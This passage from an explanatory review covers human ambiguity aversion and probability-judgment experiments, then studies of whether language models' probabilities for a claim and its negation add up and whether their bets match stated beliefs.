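The comparison lowered the price for the unknown bag and also raised the price for the known one. Even the highest price in the table is low. If colour made no difference, students who saw both bags would have paid about $49 in total for tickets on red and black from the 50/50 bag, although one of the two is certain to pay $100. That bag isn't ambiguous and risk aversion alone could explain the low total, so a low total isn't by itself evidence of ambiguity aversion. The evidence for ambiguity aversion is the difference in price between the bags.

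Later experiments disagree about whether that difference appears only when people make a comparison. Arlo-Costa and Helzner gave 97 students at Carnegie Mellon University a questionnaire that began with a single bag and a ticket worth $55 if a black chip came out. Two groups offered an average of $15.33 and $13.65 for the known bag, while two other groups offered $5.42 and $6.40 for the unknown bag. Excluding students who gave inconsistent answers barely changed the results. But the researchers assigned whole class sections to the groups, so the sections may have differed in other ways. The researchers also chose the winning colour, so a student who suspected that the unknown bag held few black chips had an ordinary reason to pay less.

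Dolan and Jones, in *Explaining attitudes towards ambiguity*, had 93 people value a series of gambles, one of which they played for real, and found no support for the hypothesis either. *Ambiguity in Individual Choice and Market Environments* extended the idea to markets and did find support. Fox and Tversky had anticipated some mixed results, pointing out that someone who sees only the unknown bag may still think of a 50/50 bag and compare the two. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a researcher who finds a gap can't be sure that nobody made the comparison. A researcher who asks a language model about each subject in a new conversation is using the design without a comparison, and the human evidence on that design is the least settled.

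### Do people's stated probabilities add up?

When people state probabilities instead of prices, the two sides usually do add up. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built this into *Support Theory* (1994), a theory of how people judge probability from descriptions of events. On their account, each description brings some evidence to mind, and the strength of that evidence is its support, s. The judged probability of A rather than B is

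P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose "more than 50 millimetres of rain" has a support of 6 and "50 millimetres or less" has a support of 4. Dividing each support by their total, 10, gives judged probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. These must sum to 1 because the two supports add up to the total.

This holds only if both questions describe the two sides in the same way. According to the theory, a description usually has more support if it lists the ways the event could happen. If "50 millimetres or less" is reworded as "a dry month, a few showers, or steady rain up to 50 millimetres", the event stays the same, but the description's support might rise from 4 to 5. The judged probability of not-A would then be 5/11, or about 0.45. A researcher who used the short description when asking about A and the long one when asking about not-A would get 0.60 and 0.45, which total 1.05.

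The theory also explains why the sums exceed 1 with three or more outcomes. Someone who judges the chance of a home win compares it with "any other result", a vague description that has less support than a draw and an away win would have in total if considered separately. The same happens when the person judges the draw and the away win, so all three probabilities are too high. *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity* (2000) notes that estimates for three or more outcomes often add up to far more than 1, while those for two outcomes typically total about 1.

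That paper, though, questions whether people's feelings of certainty are equally consistent. The percentage scale alone may produce the result, since anyone who says 60% can work out that 40% is left. *Familiarity Bias and Belief Reversal in Relative Likelihood Judgment* (Fox, 2000) reports some evidence for this. People asked which of two events was more likely tended to choose the more familiar one, but they also tended to choose its complement over the complement of the unfamiliar event. Fewer of them favoured the familiar event when they gave numbers. Fox's explanation is that people look for evidence in favour of whatever the question names, and find it more easily for familiar things. If so, some of the extra money that Heath and Tversky's students paid for both sides of familiar questions may reflect their beliefs rather than their preferences.

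When people give numerical probabilities for a claim and its complement, the two commonly add up to 1, but not always. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues report experiments in which the total was more than 1 in some cases and less than 1 in others. The original form of support theory allows neither, so they extended it to fit these results.

The prices people give for both sides can total less than the payout even when their stated probabilities sum to exactly 1, because people may not weight outcomes by their probabilities. Studies of lotteries suggest that people give too much weight to small chances and too little to moderate and large ones. Tversky and Fox extended this idea to events with unknown odds in *Weighing Risk and Uncertainty* (1995). In their two-stage account, a person first judges how likely an event is, then turns that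 judgment into a decision weight, which is how much the event counts in a choice. Suppose someone judges both A and not-A to be 0.5 and gives each a decision weight of 0.42. If an extra dollar is always worth the same to them, they will pay $42 for a ticket that pays $100 on either side, or $84 for a pair that is certain to pay $100.

Matching probabilities remove this distortion if the person weights known and unknown odds the same way. The person then also gives a weight of 0.42 to the lottery with a known chance of 0.5, so they are indifferent between it and the ticket, and the two matching probabilities sum to 1. If the matching probabilities still sum to less than 1, the person must be treating unknown odds differently from known ones.

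Professional experience may correct how people price bets with known odds without making their probability judgments coherent. Fox, Rogers and Tversky (1996), in *Options Traders Exhibit Subadditive Decision Weights*, had options traders price lotteries with known odds and bets on future share prices. The traders priced the lotteries at their average payoff, as a risk-neutral agent would. Their prices for the bets on shares still violated expected utility theory. Fox and colleagues trace this to the traders' probability judgments, which gave the parts of an event a higher total probability than the whole event.

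### Separating attitude from belief

A low price for one ticket could mean that the buyer thinks the claim is unlikely or that they dislike the kind of uncertainty involved. Making odds vaguer can also change what people believe, by moving their estimates towards the middle. Heath and Tversky asked people to imagine that they worked for an insurer and had estimated the chance of a defective product at 0.01. Of those told that they felt confident in the estimate, 45% expected to revise it upwards, compared with 75% of those told that they felt considerable uncertainty. When the estimate was 0.90, 29% of the confident group and 58% of the uncertain group expected to revise it downwards.

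Pricing both sides helps to distinguish doubt that pulls beliefs toward the middle from ambiguity aversion. If doubt moves a belief in A from 0.90 to 0.80, it should move the belief in not-A from 0.10 to 0.20. These changes cancel, so the two prices have the same sum as before, whereas ambiguity aversion lowers the sum.

Baillon, Huang, Selim and Wakker (2018), in *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*, turned this idea into two indices that a researcher can calculate without knowing anyone's beliefs. The researcher divides the possibilities into three events, exactly one of which will happen. She finds a person's matching probability for each event, and for each combination of two. Write S for the average of the three single events and C for the average of the three combinations. The indices are

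ambiguity aversion: b = 1 − S − C

insensitivity: a = 1 − 3(C − S).

A person who treats unknown odds like known ones scores 0 on both b and insensitivity. A positive b indicates ambiguity aversion, and a negative b indicates a liking for ambiguity. Insensitivity measures how little a person's matching probabilities respond to changes in likelihood. It reaches 1 when the average matching probability for combinations of events is no higher than the average for single events.

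Beliefs cancel because the negation of each single event is the combination of the other two. Suppose a person's matching probability for an event E is t + k·P(E), where P(E) is their belief and t and k describe their attitude. For E and its negation together, the total is

t + k·P(E) + t + k·(1 − P(E)) = 2t + k.

P(E) cancels when an event and its negation are added, so all three pairs give the same total. Hence S + C = 2t + k and b = 1 − 2t − k. The beliefs in the single events sum to 1 and those in the combinations sum to 2, so S = t + k/3, C = t + 2k/3, and the other index is a = 1 − k.

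This example again uses rainfall at De Bilt and assumes that t is 0.10 and k is 0.70. The researcher sees only the three columns on the right.

| Rain in March | Belief | Matching probability | Matching probability of the negation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mm or less | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| More than 50, up to 70 mm | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| More than 70 mm | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

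S is 1.00/3, or about 0.33, and C is 1.70/3, or about 0.57. The ambiguity aversion index is 0.10 and the insensitivity index is 0.30. If the person's beliefs were instead 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70, most of the matching probabilities would change, but the sums and both indices would not. The beliefs cancel out exactly only when attitude transforms them linearly, as in this formula. If the relationship is curved, the indices can still depend partly on the beliefs.

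A test with only two sides measures 2t + k and can't separate t from k. Someone with t = 0.20 and k = 0.60 would have matching probabilities of 0.74 for a claim they believe to degree 0.90 and 0.26 for its negation. These sum to 1, so the person passes, even though they respond to differences in likelihood only 60% as strongly as they should.

### A taste, a suspicion or a mistake?

The indices measure people's attitude to ambiguity but don't explain it. Some theories treat ambiguity aversion as a taste, much like risk aversion. In one well-known model, a person judges each bet by the worst probability in a range. This lowers both prices, as with Walley's buying prices, but the person would still value the two tickets together at the full prize.

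Chen suspects that people are instead protecting themselves from someone who knows more. Usually the experimenter has filled the urn, or could find out what is in it. Outside the laboratory, it is often wise to be wary of betting against a better-informed opponent, and this caution can lower both prices without any incoherence. For example, an urn might be equally likely to contain 80 red balls and 20 green, or the reverse, and a dealer who knows which it is might sell tickets only on the rarer colour. Any ticket on offer then has a 0.20 chance of winning, so a sensible buyer pays at most 20 cents for whichever colour the dealer offers. The prices for red and green total 40 cents. In Ellsberg's case the bettor picks the colour, so the experimenter can't use this knowledge against the bettor, and Chen thinks people are applying a good rule in a situation it doesn't fit.

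To test this, Chen let other participants determine the contents of the urn, so that the experimenter knew no more than the person betting. People then preferred the ambiguous bet. But Chen's ambiguous bets also paid slightly more, so people might have chosen them because they liked ambiguity or because they were indifferent to it. Other attempts to remove the experimenter's advantage have given mixed results. Chen cites a 2020 experiment in which fellow participants filled the urn, which found no ambiguity aversion. In a 2015 experiment, balls bounced at random through a box of nails to determine the urn's contents, and most people still avoided the ambiguous bet. Chen objects that the researchers had told participants they wanted the contents to be unpredictable, which may have encouraged participants to avoid that bet.

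People may also avoid ambiguity because they have difficulty with compound odds. A compound lottery has a lottery as its prize. An urn with an unknown mixture resembles one, since chance or some other process first sets the mixture and a draw then determines the colour. If every mixture is equally likely, the overall chance of red is exactly 0.5, but a person has to combine the two stages to see it. Kuzmics and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Yoram Halevy in which the people who avoided ambiguity were mostly those who failed to combine the stages of lotteries with known odds. A later study found a much weaker link.

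Kuzmics and colleagues designed an experiment in which a preference for known odds should not lead to the usual choice. Participants could bet on white from an urn with 49 white and 51 red balls, or on green or yellow from an urn with an unknown mixture of the two. A winning bet paid $10. Before seeing two balls drawn from the unknown urn, each put back after the draw, participants chose a bet for each possible result: two greens, green then yellow, yellow then green, or two yellows.

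The most common plan, which 13 of the 27 participants chose, was to bet on green after two greens, on yellow after two yellows, and on white after a mixed result. Betting on green after green-yellow and on yellow after yellow-green is always better than betting on white. If the urn's share of green is g, those bets win with probability g and 1 − g. The two mixed results are equally likely whatever g is, so averaged over the two, the bets have a known chance of exactly 50%, compared with white's known 49%.

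Of the 27 participants, 18 chose a plan that another plan beats in this way, about the same proportion as avoid ambiguity in ordinary Ellsberg experiments. With so few participants, the true proportion could be anywhere from 46% to 83%. Of the 17 who bet on white after both mixed results, 15 said they would also have bet on white without seeing any balls. These results count against theories in which people judge a whole plan and dislike its unknown odds. They don't rule out that people dislike unknown odds in each bet separately, since someone who considered only green-yellow would still face unknown odds.

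Kuzmics and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yang and Yao (2017) that puts both sides into a single bet. Participants choose between a 50/50 urn of white and red balls and an urn with an unknown mix. Two balls are drawn from the chosen urn, and the first is put back before the second draw. Participants win a prize if the first ball is white and the same prize again if the second is red. If the share of white balls is w, the expected number of prizes is w + (1 − w) = 1 for either urn. The chances of winning both prizes and of winning neither are each w(1 − w). This chance is largest when w is 0.5, so the 50/50 urn carries the most risk. Anyone who dislikes risk should therefore choose the unknown urn, whatever they think of ambiguity. Depending on the version of the experiment, between 27% and 52% of participants made choices that contradict both expected utility and the standard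 theories of ambiguity aversion.

All these explanations can produce two low prices for the same unknown urn, so researchers have to look at what changes them.

| Explanation | Prices for A and not-A | What should change the prices |
|---|---|---|
| Taste for known odds | Both below the price of a lottery with the same chance | Offering both tickets together, which makes the payment certain |
| Preference for familiar subjects | Both high for familiar subjects, both low for unfamiliar ones | Changing the subject; on the comparative ignorance hypothesis, showing only one subject |
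| Suspicion of someone who knows more | Both low | Making sure that nobody else can know more |
| Difficulty with compound odds | Both low, including for two-stage lotteries with known odds | Working out the combined odds for the person |

People may also differ in which explanation applies to them. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed how 154 people divided money among three outcomes, one with a known probability of one third and two with unknown probabilities. On average they were mildly averse to ambiguity, but that average describes few of them well, because a model of ambiguity attitudes fitted 42.9% of them better and a model with a single set of probabilities fitted 44.8% better.

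## Do the probabilities that models state for a claim and its negation add up?

The probabilities that models state for a claim and its negation often don't add up to 1, although some recent models come within a percentage point or two. When people assign probabilities to both, the total is usually about 1. Early research found that language models' probability judgments went wrong in some of the same ways as people's, but models were worse than people at giving two probabilities that add up to 1.

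### Early tests

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England in 2025. The models judged each event alone and in combinations such as "A and B" and "B but not A". The researchers then added and subtracted the answers in ways that should always give zero. For example,

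P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B) = 0,

because "A or B" happens exactly when A happens or B happens without it. The models' totals missed zero in the pattern psychologists had found in people: the more the plus signs outnumbered the minus signs, the higher the total. Larger models missed by less, but none was fully coherent.

One explanation that Zhu and Griffiths favour is that people and models start from coherent probabilities but pull every answer towards 0.5. Suppose a model believes a claim to degree x and states 0.8x + 0.1. Each answer then contains an extra 0.1, so the formula above gives 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1 instead of zero. But a claim and its negation come to

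0.8x + 0.1 + 0.8(1 − x) + 0.1 = 1.

A model with this bias would therefore fail Zhu and Griffiths's tests but still give probabilities for A and not-A that sum to 1. They didn't test that sum.

In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) asked models for the probability of a claim and of its negation. They used claims that nobody can settle with certainty, such as one comparing the average IQ of left-handed and right-handed people, and checked each negation by hand. They took the average of five answers as the model's probability. The sum of GPT-4o's two probabilities differed from 1 by more than 0.05 on 82% of 100 pairs, and by more than 0.15 on 46%. For the smaller Llama 3, the difference was more than 0.15 on about 90% of 400 pairs. Telling the models to think step by step made almost no difference. A pull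 towards 0.5 can't explain these gaps, since it would raise one probability by as much as it lowered the other.

Paleka and colleagues made the sum one of ten consistency checks for models that forecast real events. Their negation check starts from a stated probability p for A and q for not-A, and treats both as a market maker's prices. Under the rules of this market, a trader who moves the price of a ticket from p to r gains ln(r/p) if the claim is true and ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it is false. The trader moves the two prices to r and 1 − r, which add up to 1, and chooses r so that the profit is the same whether A is true or false. That profit is

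−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

If q = 1 − p, the two square roots are p and 1 − p, so the logarithm is zero and the trader gains nothing. Prices of 0.62 and 0.48 give a profit of about 0.0103. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure, so this pair narrowly fails. The formula is stricter near 0 and 1, so prices of 0.01 and 0.95 also fail, although their sum is only 0.04 short of 1.

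Forecasters that were more consistent across the ten checks combined were also more accurate. Consistency on some checks, such as those on conditional probabilities, correlated very strongly with accuracy, while consistency on others correlated only weakly.

### One model, two opposite errors

Li and colleagues looked more closely at where the errors come from, using 160 cases that each have three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. In 100 of the cases, the model reads two sentences and judges whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In one of these, the second sentence claims that routine screening has no effect on preventing substance abuse. Of 100 people who had labelled that case, 60 chose contradiction, 37 chose neither and 3 thought it followed. In the other 60 cases, the model judges whether passages from a medical paper support a yes, a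 no or an inconclusive answer to the paper's research question.

For each label, the researchers asked separately whether it was true that the label was X and whether it was true that the label was not X, which gave 480 pairs of questions. They put these questions to Jev, which returns probabilities instead of text, and to Qwen3.8-27B, for which they measured both the token probabilities and the probabilities it stated.

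| | Jev | Qwen, token | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average sum | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Pairs that miss by more than 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs with both answers above 0.5 | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with both answers below 0.5 | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Qwen's probabilities for a claim and its negation miss a sum of 1 by a wide margin less often than Jev's, but Qwen's average error is almost twice as large. Qwen states only a few different numbers, and 0.95 and 0.05 make up 70% of its answers. When it gives 0.95 to one side and 0.05 to the other, the sum is exactly 1, but when it gives 0.95 to both, the sum is too high by 0.90.

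Qwen's two measures err in opposite directions. A system that accepts any claim with a probability above 0.5 would therefore reject both sides of many questions under one measure and accept both sides of some questions under the other, even though the model is the same.

Token probabilities tend to exaggerate whichever answer the model rates more likely, but this alone would not lower the sum. If a belief of 0.33 became 0.05 and a belief of 0.67 became 0.95, the total would still be 1. Qwen's token probabilities must also be biased towards "no".

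Li and colleagues traced these leanings to particular forms of question, without using the correct labels. Exactly one of the three labels applies, so a coherent model's answers must average one third across the labels for "is the label X?" and two thirds for "is the label not X?" They also asked the negated question without the word "not", by naming the other two labels.

| Question | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen, token | Qwen, stated |
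|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the label X? | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.238 | 0.342 |
| Is the label not X? | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.498 | 0.713 |
| Is the label Y or Z? | 0.667 | 0.624 | 0.435 | not asked |

Jev and Qwen's stated probabilities have the same average sum of 1.05, but for different reasons. Jev gives too high a probability that any given label applies, while Qwen gives too high a probability that a label doesn't apply. Qwen's token probabilities are too low in every row. They are lowest relative to the coherent average when the question names the other two labels, so the word "not" can't be the only cause. The worst case is the label for a sentence that follows from another, where Qwen's token probabilities average 0.11 for the label and 0.42 for its negation, a total of 0.53.

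Jev's probabilities for a claim and its negation come closer to adding up to 1 when its answers are closer to 0 or 1. When its answer to "is the label X?" is within 0.2 of 0.5, the sum is off by 0.142 on average, but when the answer is at least 0.4 away from 0.5, the sum is off by 0.018. Qwen's token probabilities don't show this pattern. Qwen often gives a low probability that a label applies without giving a high probability to the statement that it doesn't.

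Support theory, the account of human probability judgment described earlier, only partly fits these results. It predicts that the separate probabilities for the three labels will total more than 1. Jev's do, with an average total of 1.14, but Qwen's token probabilities total only 0.71. The theory also predicts a higher probability for "Y or Z" than for "not X", but both systems gave "Y or Z" a lower one.

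Some of Jev's inconsistency may have little to do with negation. Its answers to "not X" and "Y or Z" describe the same event but differ by 0.060 on average, almost as much as its 0.064 error on a claim and its negation. Li and colleagues didn't test rewordings that preserve a question's meaning, which might have produced gaps of a similar size. They also ran only one language model, which was fairly small and had its reasoning mode switched off. They cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to 1 almost perfectly.

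### Separate and shared conversations

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B on questions about future events. They asked for the probabilities of ten events and their negations. They also compared answers to two wordings of the same question, and checked whether a broader event ever got a lower probability than a narrower one it included. When each question had its own conversation, the models broke the rule being tested in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and test. All three did badly, in different ways, on whether China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026.

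| | Blockade or quarantine | Neither | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.35 | 0.88 | 1.23 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.10 |

When the researchers asked the related questions in one conversation, the failure rate fell sharply for all three models. Across the three kinds of test, Gemini failed 10% of the time and Gemma failed in one scenario out of 30. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no set of beliefs that lasts from one conversation to the next. The first claim is well supported, but the improvement doesn't show that a model had a settled view before the first question, because it can subtract its first answer from 1 when that answer is visible.

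The failure rates in separate conversations probably make the models look worse than they are. Filbry and colleagues count any deviation from 1 as a failure, whether the sum is 1.01 or 1.23, and the models answered with some deliberate randomness. Several of the ten negations are also inexact. One pair asks whether Elon Musk will "be removed" as chief executive of Tesla before 2027 and whether he will still hold the job on 1 January 2027. If he resigned, the answer to both would be no, so a careful forecaster's probabilities should total slightly less than 1. Another pair asks whether the Cuban government will lose power before 2027 and whether it will still hold power on 1 January. If it fell and returned, the answer to both would be yes. The Taiwan question doesn't have this problem, because its two sides are exact opposites.

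Newer models do much better when the prompt supplies the evidence. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models short sets of records, such as an inspection log or the past accuracy of several news sources, and asked every question in a separate conversation. He checked whether the probabilities of a claim and its negation, or of a full set of alternatives, summed to 1. The median error was zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, 0.003 for Claude Opus 5.5, and no more than 0.02 for any model. He had chosen questions whose correct probabilities lay between 0.1 and 0.9, so the models couldn't pass just by giving probabilities near 0 or 1. But the median doesn't show how large the worst errors were, and a model can calculate an answer from records more easily than it can forecast a blockade.

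The same models made larger errors when the rule involved more than a sum. In one example, a model estimates the chance that a textile plant will close, based on reports from newspapers that may be careful or careless. The correct chance is 0.307. It must equal the chance if a particular newspaper is careful and the chance if it is careless, each weighted by how likely that is:

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

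Potash asked for all five numbers separately and compared the direct answer with the one implied by the other four. Across questions of this kind, the average difference ranged from 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol to 6.1 for Claude Haiku 5.5. So a model's probabilities for a claim and its negation can add up even when its other probabilities conflict.

### The largest guaranteed profit

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) devised a measure that covers every such rule at once. They asked 15 models about a stock's next-day return, given its returns over the previous 60 trading days, without naming the company. They used 100 stock-date pairs from late 2025. They divided each return by the stock's usual daily variation (its standard deviation) and sorted the results into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above.

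Four ranges can be combined into 14 events, such as "below −1", "0 or above" and "anything except 0 to 1", excluding the impossible event and the certain one. The 14 events form seven pairs of a claim and its negation. The researchers asked about each event in a separate conversation and required answers to four decimal places, so rounding could cause very little error.

They then calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee by using the model's 14 probabilities as ticket prices. Write pᵢ for the probability the model gives event i, and bᵢ for the number of tickets on that event that the trader buys, with a negative number for tickets sold. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens when the return falls in range j, and 0 if it doesn't. The trader's profit in range j is

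Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ).

There are four such profits, one for each range, and the guaranteed profit is the lowest of them. The trader chooses the numbers of tickets that make this lowest profit as high as possible, while trading no more than one ticket in total:

Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Without that limit, the trader could multiply any profit indefinitely. Because the objective and the limits are all linear, this is a linear program, which a computer can solve exactly.

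With only a claim and its negation, the answer is half the distance between 1 and the sum of their prices. At the earlier prices of 0.62 and 0.48, the trader sells the model half a ticket on each side for a total of 0.55. The trader must pay out 0.50 on one of the half tickets, and so keeps 0.05. The trader made 0.10 in the earlier version of this Dutch book because it used a whole ticket on each side.

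No other combination does better. To see why, suppose the true chance of A were 0.57, so that the two tickets were worth 0.57 and 0.43. Each of the model's prices would be wrong by exactly 0.05. A trader who dealt in one ticket altogether could then expect to gain at most 0.05 on average, and nobody can guarantee more than the average. For any prices p and q, the same argument gives

largest guaranteed profit = |p + q − 1| / 2.

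Similarly, for 14 events, the largest guaranteed profit equals the smallest possible value of the model's largest error, assuming the correct probabilities are coherent. This profit is zero only if the model's 14 probabilities are coherent.

The linear program can find conflicts that a test of pairs would miss. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a stock return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.0334 too low. A trader who buys a third of a ticket on each narrow event and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one gains about 0.011 whatever the stock does.

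### Coherence varies far more than accuracy

The most coherent of the 15 models was GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights. The average guaranteed profit against it was 0.0021 per ticket traded, compared with 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent. A pair's sum can differ from 1 by at most twice the guaranteed profit, so GPT-OSS-120B's worst pair for each stock was off by at most 0.0042 on average, while the limit for Mistral Small 3.2 is 0.40.

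Accuracy hardly varied by comparison. Andrews and Sarkar measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always said 0.5 would score 0.25. The models scored between 0.1966 and 0.2157. Daily stock returns are very hard to predict, which probably kept any model from doing much better than the others. Some of the newer models may have seen the results in training.

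Still, models ranked in nearly the same order for coherence as for accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. Arithmetic explains some of this. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) describes a proof that for any incoherent set of forecasts, there is a coherent set that scores better whatever happens. For a claim and its negation, subtracting half of the excess over 1 from each probability gives such a set, so 0.62 and 0.48 become 0.57 and 0.43. If the original sum differed from 1 by d, this correction lowers the average squared error of the two forecasts by d²/4, whether the claim is true or false.

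The improvement is only 0.0025 for a gap of 0.10, but it is 0.0225 for a gap of 0.30, which is more than the difference in accuracy between the best and worst of the 15 models. The least coherent models may therefore have scored badly partly because their answers conflicted, not only because they knew less about stocks. The most coherent models have gaps much too small for this to matter.

Potash found a related pattern within each model. On questions where a model's direct answer disagreed most with its other answers, the direct answer was also roughly two to five times as far from the truth. Again, part of the link is unavoidable, because two conflicting answers can't both be right. But users can treat the disagreement as a warning without knowing the outcome. Andrews and Sarkar didn't need to know outcomes either, so they could ask about a single day's return two, five and ten years in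 the future. The average guaranteed profit was between 0.0070 and 0.0080, more than three times the figure for the next day.

### How the question changes the result

Andrews and Sarkar ran most of their further experiments on GPT-OSS-120B alone. In one, they added a short note from the person requesting the forecast that had little or no bearing on the stock. One note mentioned a morning coffee, another a phone battery at 70%, and another that the person felt optimistic. Most of the seven notes made the forecasts less coherent. The largest effects came from the optimistic note and from one in which the person admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. At worst, a note made the guaranteed profit about ten times as large.

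The 70% remark could do this because it accompanied both the question about an event and the question about its negation. Suppose it moved every answer a tenth of the way towards 0.70. Probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 would become 0.61 and 0.43, which total 1.04. If the remark moved both answers a tenth of the way towards 0.50 instead, the total would stay at 1. If optimism about the stock is a reason to raise the probability of a gain, it is an equally good reason to lower the probability of a loss.

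Relevant information could also make the forecasts less coherent. Naming the company reduced coherence slightly, and adding a news headline reduced it much more. A headline may well improve a forecast, but the model can interpret it differently in each of the 14 conversations. Coherence improved when the researchers added a count of how often past returns had fallen in each range, but it got worse when they told the model to make that count itself and adjust it by judgment.

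Forecasts became more coherent when each request asked for the probabilities of an event and its negation together, but less coherent when it paired two events without such a tight logical connection. When the researchers asked about all 14 events in one request, the incoherence nearly disappeared, and the remaining errors were about as small as rounding would produce.

A model that sees all 14 questions can choose a probability for each of the four ranges and add these to get every other answer. When it sees only one question, it doesn't need to consider the other ranges. Andrews and Sarkar take this as a sign that training could encourage models to consider related events before answering a single question. The good result with all 14 questions is of limited help to users, though, because few people will ask for 14 probabilities when they want one.

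How coherent a model appears also depends on which questions it is asked. Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight events that differed only in how closely the events were logically related. For example, the probability that one stock falls sharply must equal the sum of the probabilities that it does so while a second stock ends up in each of its four ranges. When a set contained all the events in such a sum, the guaranteed profit was higher than when it contained the same number of more loosely related events. A claim and its negation are about the simplest related events, so a test limited to them will tend to make a model look more coherent than it is.

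### Is it just random noise?

To check whether random variation explained the conflicts, Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B each question five times at a temperature of 1, with a different random seed for each round. Even so, 95% of the answers were identical in all five rounds.

They then averaged the five answers to each question before calculating the profit. If the model had coherent probabilities and the conflicts came only from independent random errors, averaging would have cut the typical error by a factor of √5 and the profit by more than half. The improvement was modest, so random noise can't be the main cause of this model's conflicts. The model usually gives the same answer to the same question, and those stable answers conflict with each other.

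The test covers only repetitions of an identical prompt. A model might answer each wording consistently and still change its answer when the wording changes slightly, and the question about an event is always worded differently from the question about its negation. To address this, Potash asked some of his questions in three ways, including "What is the probability that..." and "How likely is it that...", and separated the errors that changed with the wording from those that remained.

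GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average error but different kinds of error. GLM 5.3's errors mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging its answers over several wordings would remove much of the error. Gemini 3.8 Flash's answers varied just as much, but around values that were themselves inconsistent. These results are for Potash's harder rule, the one in the textile example, and rest on only 83 sets of questions, so the estimates for individual models are rough. Nobody has yet separated the two kinds of error in this way for a claim and its negation alone.

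### The model never agrees to trade

In all of this work, the researchers treat the probability a model states as a price, without asking the model whether it would trade at that price. Andrews and Sarkar note that nobody can trade on the forecasts they collected, and that the profits they calculate only measure incoherence. Filbry and colleagues rely on de Finetti's assumption that a stated probability is a fair price, at which the model would be willing either to buy or to sell.

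A small gap between buying and selling prices would change the result. Suppose a model would buy each ticket only for s less than its stated probability and sell only for s more. If a trader's bets total one ticket, the guaranteed profit from each set then falls by s. Against Mistral Small 3.2, a margin of about 20 cents on a one-dollar ticket would wipe out the average profit. Against GPT-OSS-120B, it would take only about a fifth of a cent, a margin that human dealers routinely charge and a cautious model might too.

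## Do models bet and act in line with the probabilities they state?

Models often bet and decide in ways that their stated probabilities can't explain, although the mismatch is small in some of the strongest recent models. Researchers test this by asking for a probability in one conversation and for a bet or decision based on the same facts in another. They check whether a single degree of belief could have produced both answers. Suppose a model states a probability of 0.60 for heavy rain at De Bilt, but in a new conversation bets against it when a ticket on heavy rain has a market price of 50 cents. No agent that believed heavy rain was 60% likely and wanted to make money would make that bet.

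### Betting against a market

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, took 366 questions from Metaculus that opened after the models' knowledge cutoffs. One was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They tested seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller models with publicly available weights (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small). They measured each model's belief as a stated probability and as a token probability, based on whether it answered "T" for true or "F" for false. In a separate conversation, they gave the model an imaginary $100 and the market's probability, and required it to bet on Yes or No.

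The best bet depends on the model's utility function, so the researchers specified one in the prompt. With linear utility, every extra dollar adds the same amount of utility. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of your money does. If the model's probability of Yes is p and the market's is m, a ticket that pays $1 if the answer is Yes costs m dollars. With linear utility, the model should bet all $100 on Yes if p is above m, and on No if p is below m.

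With logarithmic utility, it should bet only part of its money. If it bets a share f on Yes, its money is multiplied by 1 + f(1 − m)/m if it wins and by 1 − f if it loses. Its expected utility is therefore, apart from a constant,

p·ln(1 + f(1 − m)/m) + (1 − p)·ln(1 − f).

The Kelly criterion gives the bet that maximizes the expected logarithm of a bettor's money. If a model believes the probability of Yes is p and the market price is m, it should bet a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of its money on Yes when p is above m, and (m − p)/m on No when p is below m. The market put the revenue question at 0.454, so a model with a belief of 0.554 and $100 should bet 0.100/0.546 of its money, or about $18.30, on Yes.

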